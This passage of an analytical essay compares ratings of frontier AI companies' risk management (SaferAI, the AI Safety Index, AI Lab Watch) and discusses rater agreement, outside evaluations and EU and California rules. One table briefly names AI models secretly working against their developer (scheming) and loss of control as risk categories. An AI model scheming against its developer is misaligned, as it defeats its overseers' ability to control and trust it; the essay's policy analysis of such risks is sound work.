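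The companies did even worse on how they arrive at a tolerance. Google DeepMind scored 10% on consulting the public or regulators, which is the mark for a bare acknowledgement, and the other eleven scored zero. All twelve scored zero on explaining how their tolerance compares with those of other industries. The American nuclear regulator, by contrast, consulted the public before it settled its safety goals.

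Two other gaps are almost as widespread. Nine companies got 0% for looking for unknown risks before release, and none got more than 10%. OpenAI promised in its first framework to keep searching for new categories of catastrophe, but dropped this from the current one. The median score was 6% for methods that could show a dangerous model won't cause harm on its own, because most frameworks that address the problem describe research plans instead of safeguards.

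### Governance that others already practise

The picture is different for governance, where the combined best marks reach 75% but the median is only 20%. Most of the pieces already exist somewhere:

- G42 has a committee of managers dedicated to AI risk.
- OpenAI's board has a safety committee that can reverse management's decisions.
- Microsoft designates senior executives who are responsible for particular risks.
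- NVIDIA commits to regular safety drills.
- Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously and protects them from retaliation.

Few companies have many of these pieces. Eight of the twelve got 0% on having an executive risk officer, and seven got 0% on internal audit. Google DeepMind and Meta, both part of the world's largest corporations, scored below the median. All twelve got 0% on whether they promise not to interfere with what outside evaluators write. Anthropic, for example, kept the right to veto METR's review of its August 2026 risk report but did not use that right.

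Some of the high marks also look generous. SaferAI gave Anthropic 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, although the criterion asks for someone who oversees the process without making the risk decisions. SaferAI notes that it isn't clear which role this officer has. Under the current policy, the officer and the chief executive make the final decision together, so the officer is closer to a risk owner than to the independent challenger Campos and colleagues wanted.

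Stelling and colleagues offer an explanation for the contrast. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and auditors, so an AI company only has to adopt them. Risk analysis for frontier AI may require methods that don't exist yet.

This is persuasive about governance but too lenient about risk tolerance. Nobody has a reliable method for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe, but a company doesn't need one to decide what chance would be too high. The British and American nuclear regulators both published figures while they still had doubts about risk estimates. Consulting the public doesn't require a new method either. A company that called a tolerance useless until somebody could compare it with an estimate would have to explain what it means by promising to keep risk at an acceptable level.

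### Three rounds and a change of method

SaferAI published its first ratings on 2 October 2024. They scored six companies on a scale from 0 to 5, as Chow (2024) reported in Time magazine in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said the ratings were meant to fill a gap while governments made no assessments of their own. A second round, scored in percentages, followed in July 2025. The detailed paper came out in December 2025, and SaferAI revised it in 2026.

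| Company | October 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.2 out of 5, "moderate" | 35% | 35% | 34% |
| OpenAI | "weak" | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | "weak" | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Meta | "very weak" | 22% | 22% | 21% |
| xAI | 0 out of 5, "very weak" | 18% | 17% | 16% |

Anthropic's score appears to have fallen from 44% (2.2 out of 5) to 35% by July 2025, and Google DeepMind's also fell, but the two rounds are hard to compare because SaferAI changed what it assessed. No company did better than "weak" in the July 2025 round. SaferAI first considered everything a company had published, including model cards and research papers, but later considered only the safety framework. It argued that large companies publish more, and that a model card documents what a company did once, whereas a framework commits it to a continuing practice. The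 new method is fairer between companies, but it would have lowered the scores of those with a lot of published research even if they had changed nothing.

Part of the decline was probably real. Stelling and colleagues list changes to the frameworks that lowered their scores under the new criteria. Anthropic had narrowed its security standard a week before releasing the first model that had to meet it, and had dropped a numerical safety margin. Google DeepMind had removed its fixed schedule for testing models and made some safeguards depend on whether the rest of the industry adopted them. SaferAI could measure the effect of these changes by scoring the original frameworks against the 65 criteria.

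xAI's rise from zero is easier to interpret. In October 2024 it had published almost nothing about risk management, according to Campos, and by the following July it had at least a draft framework.

The changes in total scores since July 2025 are too small to mean much. Anthropic's one-point loss is mostly rounding, because its scores in the four dimensions are the same, to the nearest percent, in both versions of the paper. xAI weakened its framework in August 2025, for instance by replacing "would" with "may" in several commitments, but its total fell by only two points. Google DeepMind's total didn't change, although SaferAI lists five ways in which version 3.0 of the company's framework is weaker than version 2.0. Either improvements elsewhere offset these weaknesses, or each one lowered the score too little to show.

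### How much the raters' judgement matters

SaferAI also changed scores for Meta and OpenAI between the paper's December 2025 version and its revision, although neither company had updated its framework. It lowered Meta's score for its promise to stop development from 75% to 50% and raised OpenAI's from 25% to 50%. As a result, OpenAI overtook Meta as the leader in risk analysis and evaluation, with 28% to Meta's 27%. Meta had previously led by 30% to 25%.

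Each company's total moved by only about 0.8 points as a result, because averaging over 65 criteria reduces the effect of a single doubtful mark. But revising a few marks can shift a total by one or two points, which is as large as Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

Recalculating the scores also reveals minor errors. For example, with the weights in the appendix, Anthropic's score for processes that give positive evidence of safety should be 16%, not 14%. Correcting this would change Anthropic's total by less than a tenth of a point. Outsiders can find such errors only because SaferAI publishes its scores.

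The weights are a matter of judgement too. Anthropic leads in treatment and governance, and OpenAI leads in identification and analysis. If those last two counted twice as much as the other dimensions, OpenAI would come first with 32% to Anthropic's 31%. Cohere, Naver and Magic would stay near the bottom under almost any weights, since they score low on nearly every dimension.

Adding up the marks causes a bigger problem than the choice of weights, because strength in one area can make up for any weakness in another. Setting a tolerance is worth 8.75 points of the total. A policy of stopping when safeguards are inadequate is worth 3.25, and so is showing that the thresholds and safeguards together keep risk below the tolerance. A framework that had none of the three but was perfect in every other respect would score about 85%, even though it would allow the company to keep going at any level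 of risk.

Aviation regulators don't allow this kind of trade-off. They reject a design that breaks the single-failure rule, however good its other features are. A rater could similarly cap the total score of any framework that lacks a stopping rule.

### Frameworks that have since changed

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The revised paper mentions the new policy, version 3, but the score of 34% is for version 2.2. Anthropic received 50% for its policy of pausing. Under the paper's weights, losing all of that credit would lower its total by 1.6 points. The most controversial change in the policy's history could therefore lower Anthropic's score about as much as an improved audit would raise it.

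Version 3 might also gain points elsewhere. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of its risk reports, and the trust can approve the reviewers. SaferAI could reasonably give credit for both, and the new total might be close to the old one.

The published scores also predate several changes to the frameworks. xAI has replaced the framework that SaferAI scored twice, Meta has a newer one, and OpenAI has added a second document. The main gaps seem to remain. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading companies' newer, fuller frameworks still sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to make decisions.

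### Promises and practice

SaferAI acknowledges that it assesses whether a company has made a commitment, not how good the commitment is, and that a company may do more or less than it commits to in writing.

xAI scored 58% for its risk culture, second only to Anthropic. It earned this partly by declaring that it "seriously considers safety and security" and by writing that it may survey its employees about future developments. In July 2025 the same company released Grok 4 without a model card, although its draft framework had committed it to sharing test results.

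Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top score, 43%, for monitoring whether their safeguards still work. Yet for the eleven months to April 2026, Anthropic didn't notice that its bioweapon filters weren't running on conversations with contractors. SaferAI published its scores during those months and had no way of knowing about the lapse, which nothing in the framework would have revealed.

A rating can also understate how well a company manages risk, because it doesn't count standards that are missing from the company's framework. OpenAI, for example, cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of a standard for the model's behaviour that it had never published.

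Stelling and colleagues reply that companies have little reason to keep harmless parts of their risk management secret, so a gap in the document may well reflect a gap in practice. This is convincing for governance, because announcing a risk committee reveals nothing useful to a competitor or an attacker. It is less convincing for security details and the pass marks for tests, which companies may have good reasons to withhold.

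SaferAI also noticed that some companies with small safety teams scored higher than companies with larger ones. SaferAI suggests that a safety team that can't influence its company's public promises may not influence its decisions either. This may be right, but a company whose models are close to a danger threshold also has more to lose by making promises, so it might promise less in its framework.

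The earlier version of the paper warned that ratings could encourage "safetywashing", in which companies write impressive commitments and ignore them. SaferAI answered that commitments are only a starting point and that somebody has to review compliance. Its own method doesn't check compliance, so a company that makes a promise and breaks it gets a higher score than one that never made it.

### A yardstick of its own making

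SaferAI rates companies against criteria it developed from its own theory, and a company might object to that. The criteria would also seem to disadvantage anyone who prefers fixed safety constraints to probabilities, as Dobbe does. But the penalty is modest, since a company that stated its tolerance clearly in words and developed it through a proper process would lose fewer than five points of its total for leaving out the probabilities. SaferAI also took most of its principles from older industries, and Stelling and colleagues point out that many of the criteria match practices that AI experts broadly supported in a 2023 survey.

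SaferAI's work for G42 is a more ordinary conflict of interest. The paper discloses that SaferAI contributed to G42's framework, which it then ranked third overall and second in governance. An auditor who had helped write a client's accounts would normally have to let someone else do the audit.

This makes little difference to the general findings, however. Without G42, the ceiling of 54% would fall by about 1.5 percentage points, mostly because no other company has a proper risk committee. G42 scored only 7% for setting a risk tolerance, the same as Microsoft and Amazon. Even with SaferAI's help, it didn't publish a numerical tolerance, which SaferAI considers fundamental.

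SaferAI's funding raises a similar question. Chow reported that in 2024 it got most of its money from Founders Pledge, a nonprofit, and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, which came first in every round of the ratings. SaferAI doesn't seem to have been especially lenient with Anthropic, since it criticised the company's weakened security standard and lowered its score. SaferAI has published its marks and reasons, so sceptics can check whether Anthropic's marks were too generous.

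### What a low score shows about a young field

Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores may be natural in a field this new. The first AI safety framework dates from September 2023. In American nuclear power, 32 years passed between the Atomic Energy Act and the safety goals, and companies built most of the country's reactors during that time. But those reactors needed licences throughout, so the public didn't have to rely on the operators' own policies while the regulator decided on the goals.

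The scale makes all scores look low. A company that treated every criterion adequately, with some important gaps, would get 50%, and the median of 18% lies between bare acknowledgement and partial treatment. Scores for a nuclear operator or an airline on comparable criteria would provide a useful reference point. Without one, Anthropic's 34% is clearly well below SaferAI's ideal, but readers can't tell how far it is below the score of a company that manages catastrophic risk competently.

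The field's youth explains the lack of methods better than the lack of auditors, and it hardly explains why companies drop commitments. OpenAI dropped its safety drills and its search for unknown dangers. Google DeepMind used to define one threshold for automated research as roughly doubling the 2020–2024 pace of progress, but later wrote only of "substantially accelerating" progress. Companies may make such changes because they have learned that a rule was badly designed. Anthropic explained at length why it gave up its promise to pause. SaferAI found no clear justification for several of xAI's and Google DeepMind's changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether those companies had learned something or only wanted more freedom.

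How much this matters depends on what the frameworks are for. Stelling and colleagues distinguish documents that help a company learn how to manage risk from documents that let others hold it to account. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" are reasonable in the first kind, since nobody yet knows which practices work, but they are a serious defect in the second, because a company can hardly violate a commitment worded that way. The twelve frameworks are closer to the first kind, but lawmakers have begun to treat them as the second.

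## The AI Safety Index and disagreement between raters

SaferAI rates only what companies write in their safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also grades what they do, such as how they test their models and treat whistleblowers. Its fourth edition, for summer 2026, came out in July and covers nine companies, using evidence up to 3 June. The institute still listed it as current in early December.

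The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (how a company plans to keep control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. The evidence comes from public documents, news reports, test results and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, then give the companies letter grades in the domains they know best.

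Each member of this panel decides how much weight to give each indicator, whereas SaferAI fixes the weight of each criterion in advance. The institute averages the members' grades within each domain and then averages the six domains. It uses the American scale, on which an A is worth 4 points, a B 3, a C 2 and a D 1.

| Company | Overall grade | Score, July 2026 | Score, December 2025 | Grade for safety frameworks |
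|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.67 | B− |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.31 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 2.08 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.10 | C− |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | 1.12 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | 0.98 | D− |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.17 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 1.02 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not rated | F |

Letter grades can exaggerate small changes. OpenAI fell from C+ to C because its score slipped from 2.31 to 2.28, below the 2.3 required for a C+. Neighbouring grades are about a third of a point apart, so if all seven experts had graded OpenAI in all six domains, lowering four of their 42 grades by one step would have been enough to cause this drop. Not every expert graded every domain, so it may have taken fewer. Between the two editions, Trager also joined the panel and the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use. These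 factors can hardly explain xAI's much larger fall.

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D− for safety frameworks, though neither had published one. The index attributes their ratings largely to the Chinese rules they operate under. DeepSeek operates under the same rules and has no framework either, but it got an F.

### What the panel wants changed

The index's reviewers complained that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, and said this had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The overall grades barely reflect this. Anthropic dropped its pledge between the two editions, and its score fell by only 0.01. Improvements elsewhere may have offset the change, but a reader who saw only the C+ would not know that the company's policy had changed.

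The institute wants Anthropic to restore the pledge and replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. It asks OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for measurable thresholds, and wants OpenAI to notify the authorities when a model crosses one. A threshold can be measurable without being tied to risk. For example, xAI's old limit of 1 in 20 restricted queries was easy to check, but nobody could say how much danger it allowed. The institute's recommendations don't include a figure for tolerable risk either.

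By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The institute notes that the three companies would stop only if well-funded competitors in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. None of the three defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

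### Why Meta's scores differ so much

Ratings that measure the same quality should give similar results. AI Lab Watch (2025), a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, scored companies on what they were doing to prevent extreme risks. Its July 2025 scores provide a third set of ratings for the five developers.

| Company | AI Safety Index, overall | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
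| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | 34% | 27% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | 33% | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | 20% | 21% |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | 21% | 5% |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | 16% | 3% |

All three raters put Anthropic first and xAI last. They disagree most about Meta, which SaferAI places a point above Google DeepMind and AI Lab Watch places 16 points below it. Readers can trace the 16-point gap using AI Lab Watch's published weights.

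| AI Lab Watch category | Weight | Google DeepMind | Meta | Effect on the gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 29% | 1% | 7.6 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 56% | 28% | 3.9 |
| Planning | 6% | 26% | 0% | 1.6 |
| Preventing scheming (models secretly working against their developer) | 21% | 8% | 2% | 1.3 |
| Sharing information about risks | 8% | 13% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 5% | 0% | 0.6 |
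| Preventing misuse | 12% | 4% | 0% | 0.5 |

Nearly half of the gap comes from risk assessment, which includes testing models for dangerous abilities. Meta got almost no points for risk assessment, and 3.9 of its 4.6 points came from its safety research.

SaferAI doesn't count such work, and Meta's framework had a real strength. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), a sheet of marks from the index's summer 2025 edition, uses SaferAI's format and gives Meta 33% for risk identification, compared with 17% for Google DeepMind. Meta did worse than Google DeepMind on covering known risks (13% to 18%), which counts for 40%, and both got zero on the search for unknown ones, which counts for 20%. Meta's lead must therefore come from the remaining 40%, which is about risk models:

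Meta: (33 − 0.4 × 13) ÷ 0.4 ≈ 70%

Google DeepMind: (17 − 0.4 × 18) ÷ 0.4 ≈ 25%

Meta had described fairly well how a disaster could happen but, according to AI Lab Watch, had done very little to find out whether its own models could cause one.

The same pattern appears within the AI Safety Index. Google DeepMind and Meta are one step apart on safety frameworks (C and C−) and on governance and accountability (C− and D+), but three steps apart on risk assessment (C+ and D+) and four on information sharing (B− and D+). So the raters differ about Meta mostly because they answer different questions. Somebody who wants to know how carefully a company handles its current models would learn little from SaferAI's total.

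### Raters that share their material

Agreement between the index and SaferAI is weaker evidence than it seems, because their ratings are not fully independent. The four indicators in the index's safety frameworks domain are SaferAI's four dimensions. SaferAI also gave the institute the evidence behind its own ratings, and the institute drew on it for the material it sent to the panel, which did the scoring.

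The overlap was greater in the summer 2025 edition because the material included percentages. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) gives Anthropic 48% and Meta 15% for governance, and SaferAI's later paper gives them 49% and 15%. An expert who had those figures while choosing a letter grade could hardly have formed an independent opinion. A later sheet for the winter edition instead compares the companies' frameworks with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

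In the current edition, the panel's ranking of the five developers on safety frameworks differs from SaferAI's only in that Google DeepMind and Meta are swapped. Five companies can be ranked in 120 ways, and only five of those match a given ranking exactly or after one swap of neighbours, so two raters who ranked at random would agree this closely about 4% of the time. Shared criteria and evidence are a good explanation for the agreement, unlike chance. If SaferAI overlooked something important about frameworks in general, the panel was likely to overlook it too.

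The index also draws on AI Lab Watch. Its existential safety domain uses that site's list of companies' safety research, with additions for newer papers and for companies the site didn't cover. So none of the three ratings is fully independent of the others.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a more independent comparison by the university research centre Stanford CRFM, scores how much developers disclose about their models. Among six companies that it rated in 2023, 2024 and 2025, Anthropic rose from about fifth place to the top two, which fits the other ratings, but OpenAI fell from the top two to the bottom two, which does not fit them. Transparency is only part of safety, though, and the AI Safety Index gives OpenAI a respectable B− for information sharing because it covers other kinds of disclosure, such as descriptions of how a model should behave.

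The University of California, Berkeley also assessed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in April 2026, against high-priority practices for managing the risks of general-purpose AI. According to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), Berkeley found that the companies followed these practices to varying degrees and called for better documentation and controls, particularly in risk assessment and in managing models after release. SaferAI and the institute found weaknesses in the same areas, but Berkeley's findings don't help to decide between their rankings.

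### What a maturity rating needs

Maturity ratings became popular in software engineering. In the late 1980s, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed a scale to help the US Defense Department judge which contractors could reliably deliver working software. The modern version, CMMI, has five levels. At the lowest level, projects succeed mainly through individual effort. At the third, the whole organisation follows defined processes, and at the fifth, it uses measurements to keep improving them. An organisation has to meet all the requirements for a level and the ones below it, so excellent testing can't make up for a lack of planning. Trained appraisers under a certified leader interview staff and inspect records from actual projects.

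Such a rating needs defined levels, access to internal evidence, trained assessors and tests of whether assessors agree. SaferAI does best on defined levels, because it publishes what its marks mean. The institute gives its panel written scales with absolute standards, but the experts choose their own weights. The same company could therefore get a B from an expert who cares most about governance and a D from one who cares most about stopping rules.

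In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman acknowledged this weakness in AI Lab Watch. Stein-Perlman didn't feel great about the numbers and described the site mostly as a collection of information, but still thought the numbers were much better than nothing. One reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. The question applies to the other ratings too. SaferAI can say what 50% means for one criterion, but an average of 65 criteria doesn't correspond to any particular state of a company.

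The biggest difference from established ratings is the raters' access to information. The Future of Life Institute has only public information and whatever companies choose to write in its survey, and SaferAI uses even less. The institute concedes that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It can't assess how much a company spends on protecting model weights, for example, because companies rarely disclose that.

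Outsiders who test models directly have only somewhat better access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) found that most of them have been unable to examine a developer's live internal systems, which makes it hard to judge whether its safeguards are sufficient. It contrasts this with nuclear power, where evaluators commonly work on site. Companies also largely control what outsiders assess, who does it, who pays and what becomes public, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), written by a large group of researchers that includes people from SaferAI, concluded that outsiders lack reliable ways to tell whether developers' claims about safety and security are accurate.

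The institute chose eminent experts for their knowledge and lack of conflicts of interest. But expertise in AI alignment doesn't necessarily include practice in applying a grading scale the same way as six colleagues. SaferAI's raters know their scale well because their organisation wrote it, but nobody has shown that another team would give the same marks based on the same documents.

Software engineers began testing that kind of agreement in the 1990s, during trials of an international standard for assessing software processes. They had separate groups of assessors rate an organisation from the same evidence and compared the results. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

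κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by luck) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by luck)

Suppose two raters decide whether a company deserves any credit on each of 100 criteria. Each gives no credit on 60 and some credit on 40, and they agree on 70 of the 100. If they had assigned their marks at random in the same proportions, we would expect them to agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the criteria. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.38, which means their agreement is 38% of the way from the level expected by chance to perfect agreement. This correction matters for AI ratings because so many of SaferAI's marks are zero that two raters marking at random in similar proportions would often agree.

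Outsiders can't calculate kappa for either of the current ratings. SaferAI's raters revised their marks together until they mostly agreed, so there is no second set of independent marks. The institute has separate grades from several experts, which the calculation needs, but it keeps them confidential and publishes only averages. A governance grade of B could mean that every expert gave a B, or that half gave an A and half a C. The institute could publish the spread of grades without revealing who gave them.

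By the standards of CMMI, the AI ratings are closer to structured reviews of documents and disclosures than to measurements of maturity. They are precise enough to separate Anthropic from Mistral, but not to support small differences in rank or changes of a few hundredths of a point. They also establish that none of the companies SaferAI rated states a full risk tolerance, which anyone can check by reading the documents.

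Even perfect agreement between assessors wouldn't show that a high rating means a catastrophe is less likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found only limited evidence of how well AI risk management works in practice, and noted that a lack of standardisation makes compliance harder to assess. Researchers could compare ratings with records of smaller incidents, such as the months when Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off, but companies that monitor better and disclose more would report more incidents.

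### Whether outside assessment changes what companies do

The most systematic evidence on companies' reactions concerns tests of models, not ratings of frameworks. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper, Singh and colleagues, Harvard, November 2026) reviewed 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, dated March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings about advanced models. The paper classified 211 of them as adverse findings that might indicate a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own frameworks, and 179 of those met its criteria for significant risk.

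They then looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They found none for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). Governments or other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

These figures probably understate the effect of outside testing. A response counted only if it was public and the company explicitly attributed it to the finding. A company that fixed a problem quietly, or without crediting the people who found it, would appear not to have responded. Evaluators who test a model before release may also report a flaw privately, so the company can fix it before anyone writes about it. The 14% of findings with a documented response is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how often companies act. But the public can't rely on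 improvements it can't see, and the study shows that companies rarely report what they did.

The Belfer Center study also compared AI evaluators with bodies that oversee food, medicines, energy, transport and finance. It recommended formal rules for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. RAND likewise drew its lessons on AI security from regimes that enforce standards in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries. SaferAI and the institute can only publish another score, whereas an aviation regulator that finds a dangerous fault can order airlines to fix it and ground the aircraft until they do.

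Ratings of frameworks probably have less effect than tests of models, because a tester who finds a way around a filter gives the company a specific flaw to fix, whereas a rater who finds that it has no risk tolerance is asking for a difficult and possibly expensive commitment.

Repeated rating has not prevented companies from getting worse. In the 2025 edition of Stanford CRFM's transparency index, Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14. New indicators that Stanford added that year may explain part of the decline. But Meta and OpenAI fell much further than most other companies that faced the same changes, and both had been near the top when the ratings began.

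Meta's score from SaferAI rose from 14% in 2024 to 22% in July 2025, according to MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025). Between those ratings, Meta published its first safety framework, which it had promised at the Seoul summit before SaferAI had rated any company. Meta's rise in the AI Safety Index in 2026 followed a more detailed framework, but deadlines under American and European laws were also approaching. Nobody has compared rated companies with similar unrated ones, so it is hard to separate the effect of ratings from the effects of laws, promises and publicity.

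The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) listed changes that companies could make to raise their scores "with relatively modest effort". It recommended that Anthropic publish its full whistleblowing policy and explain how each of its tests relates to a particular risk. A year later the whistleblowing policy was no longer among the key recommendations, so Anthropic may have acted on it. The complaint about risk had broadened, and the institute now wanted the company's thresholds themselves tied to risk. A company that makes the easier changes gets a better grade, which could reflect real progress or a way to avoid the harder ones.

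Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the index's survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions, and that more than half of the companies had taken part, after little or no interest at first. He is well placed to hear about such discussions, but he also has an interest in the index's success, and outsiders can't check his claim about them. xAI, which had answered the survey for the previous edition, didn't answer this time.

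### The raters' outlook and the limits of disclosure

The critics also complain that the raters had made up their minds beforehand. Axios noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Russell warned a United Nations conference about AI in the same week. Another reviewer, David Krueger, called the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment on the index's website. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company that manages its risks well but disagrees with the ban does worse on that indicator.

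The institute answers that independent experts, not its own staff, give the grades, and that it sought reviewers with varied specialities from several parts of the world. It also concedes that reviewers' backgrounds inevitably shape their judgements. The indicator about superintelligence matters little by itself, since it is one of ten for information sharing and would make up a sixtieth of the overall score if an expert weighted those ten equally.

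The existential safety domain is a better test of how much the panel's outlook matters, since it has the lowest grades and depends most on how seriously one takes the danger. Without it, Anthropic would rise to about 2.9, a B−, and OpenAI to about 2.4, a C+. Google DeepMind would still have a C and Meta a D+. The order of the top four wouldn't change, so a pessimistic panel may lower everyone's grades without much affecting the ranking. But to a critic who considers catastrophic risk from AI far-fetched, agreement among the Index, SaferAI and AI Lab Watch would show only that all three start from the premise that the risk is serious.

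Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights. It argued that businesses using its models can build in the safety controls they need, and that letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe is itself a risk. The objection is partly valid, because one indicator is whether a company prevents users from removing safeguards by training the model further, which is very hard to do once they have the weights. But Meta, Alibaba and Z.ai have also released weights and scored higher. Mistral had published no safety framework, and the controls that a responsible business adds don't restrain somebody who downloads the model to cause harm.

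Companies score higher on all the ratings for being open, whether or not they are careful. The Future of Life Institute admits that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. The five companies that answered its survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) also have the five highest overall scores. Z.ai finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which didn't answer. xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh in the edition when it stopped answering.

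Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer questions about it. But the survey also lets a company supply evidence that its rivals lack, and taking part is one of the indicators. The raters defend this by arguing that a company that wants public trust should have to show how it manages risk. That is a reasonable rule for awarding trust, but it means a low grade can reflect how little a company disclosed as much as how safe it is.

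Funding is also a concern for outside assessment in general. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 of their own safety documents. The companies did 68% of them internally. A small group of outside evaluators, which recur across developers, did the rest, and in some cases developers helped fund the organisations that evaluated them. The rest of their funding came largely from a few philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Raters funded by donations rather than by the companies they grade still depend on a small number of donors, many of whom fund such work because they are already worried about AI.

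## Law and outside audit: the European Union, California and Washington

Unlike a rater, a government can demand documents, fine a developer or take a model off the market. The European Union and California now have laws that rely on safety frameworks, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors. None of these arrangements sets a numerical limit on the risk a developer may take.

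| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides how much risk is acceptable? | The developer, though the EU's AI Office can disagree | The developer | The developer, at least until minimum standards for internal controls appear |
| Who checks? | The AI Office and outside evaluators | State officials, who rely on reports from developers, their staff and the public | Auditors whom the developer hires |
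| What can follow a breach? | Orders to correct or withdraw a model, and fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | No legal penalty, because the commitments are voluntary |

### The European Code: measurable tiers and estimates in words

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", large-scale harms from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model can pose such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer can comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused in July 2025, but a developer that doesn't sign must meet the same legal duties another way.

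A developer that follows the Code must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each one, it must define measurable tiers of model capability, at least one of which the model has not reached. It must also justify how these tiers ensure that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and it would need a risk model to do this properly.

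These rules close one gap in the companies' own frameworks. Google DeepMind had declined to set acceptance criteria for misalignment, and OpenAI describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. The Code lets a developer use something other than tiers for unusual risks, but not for the four listed risks.

The developer must also leave a safety margin for possible errors in its assessment, such as relying on safeguards that somebody later circumvents. For example, if a tier begins at a score of 60% on a hacking test, and users might get the model to score ten percentage points higher than the developer's testers did, the developer could treat a score of 50% as reaching the tier. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

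It doesn't require numerical probabilities either. Developers must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but they may do so in words. The example formats given by Samwald and colleagues include "unlikely" for probability with "high" for impact, as well as ranges of percentages and euros.

The Code puts some pressure on developers to use numbers, because it requires at least "state-of-the-art" methods of estimation and its definition of that term goes beyond what most developers already accept. Now that Murray and colleagues have published numerical models of cyberattacks, the AI Office could argue that a developer who only rates a risk "moderate" is behind the state of the art, though this would be hard to win because the Code expressly permits such ratings.

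CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers choose how much risk is acceptable but have to fix their criteria beforehand, so that they can't adjust them around a release. However, a developer can approve its framework as late as two weeks before it puts a model on the market, and it may update the framework as it sees fit. It has to explain each change in a log and send the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days. A company could still loosen a tier while its next model was in final testing, as Anthropic did with its security standard in May 2025, but it would have to give the regulator a reason.

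Parts of the Code also depend on comparisons with other models. A developer doesn't have to meet the security requirements for a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download. This test of marginal risk is fairly sensible, because a thief would gain little by stealing such a model. A developer can also skip some duties, including outside evaluation, for a model that is about as safe as an earlier "safe reference model". Any model released before the Code came out in July 2025 can serve as the reference if the developer knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The comparison may therefore rest on a model that never went through the full assessment.

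### What the AI Office can see and do

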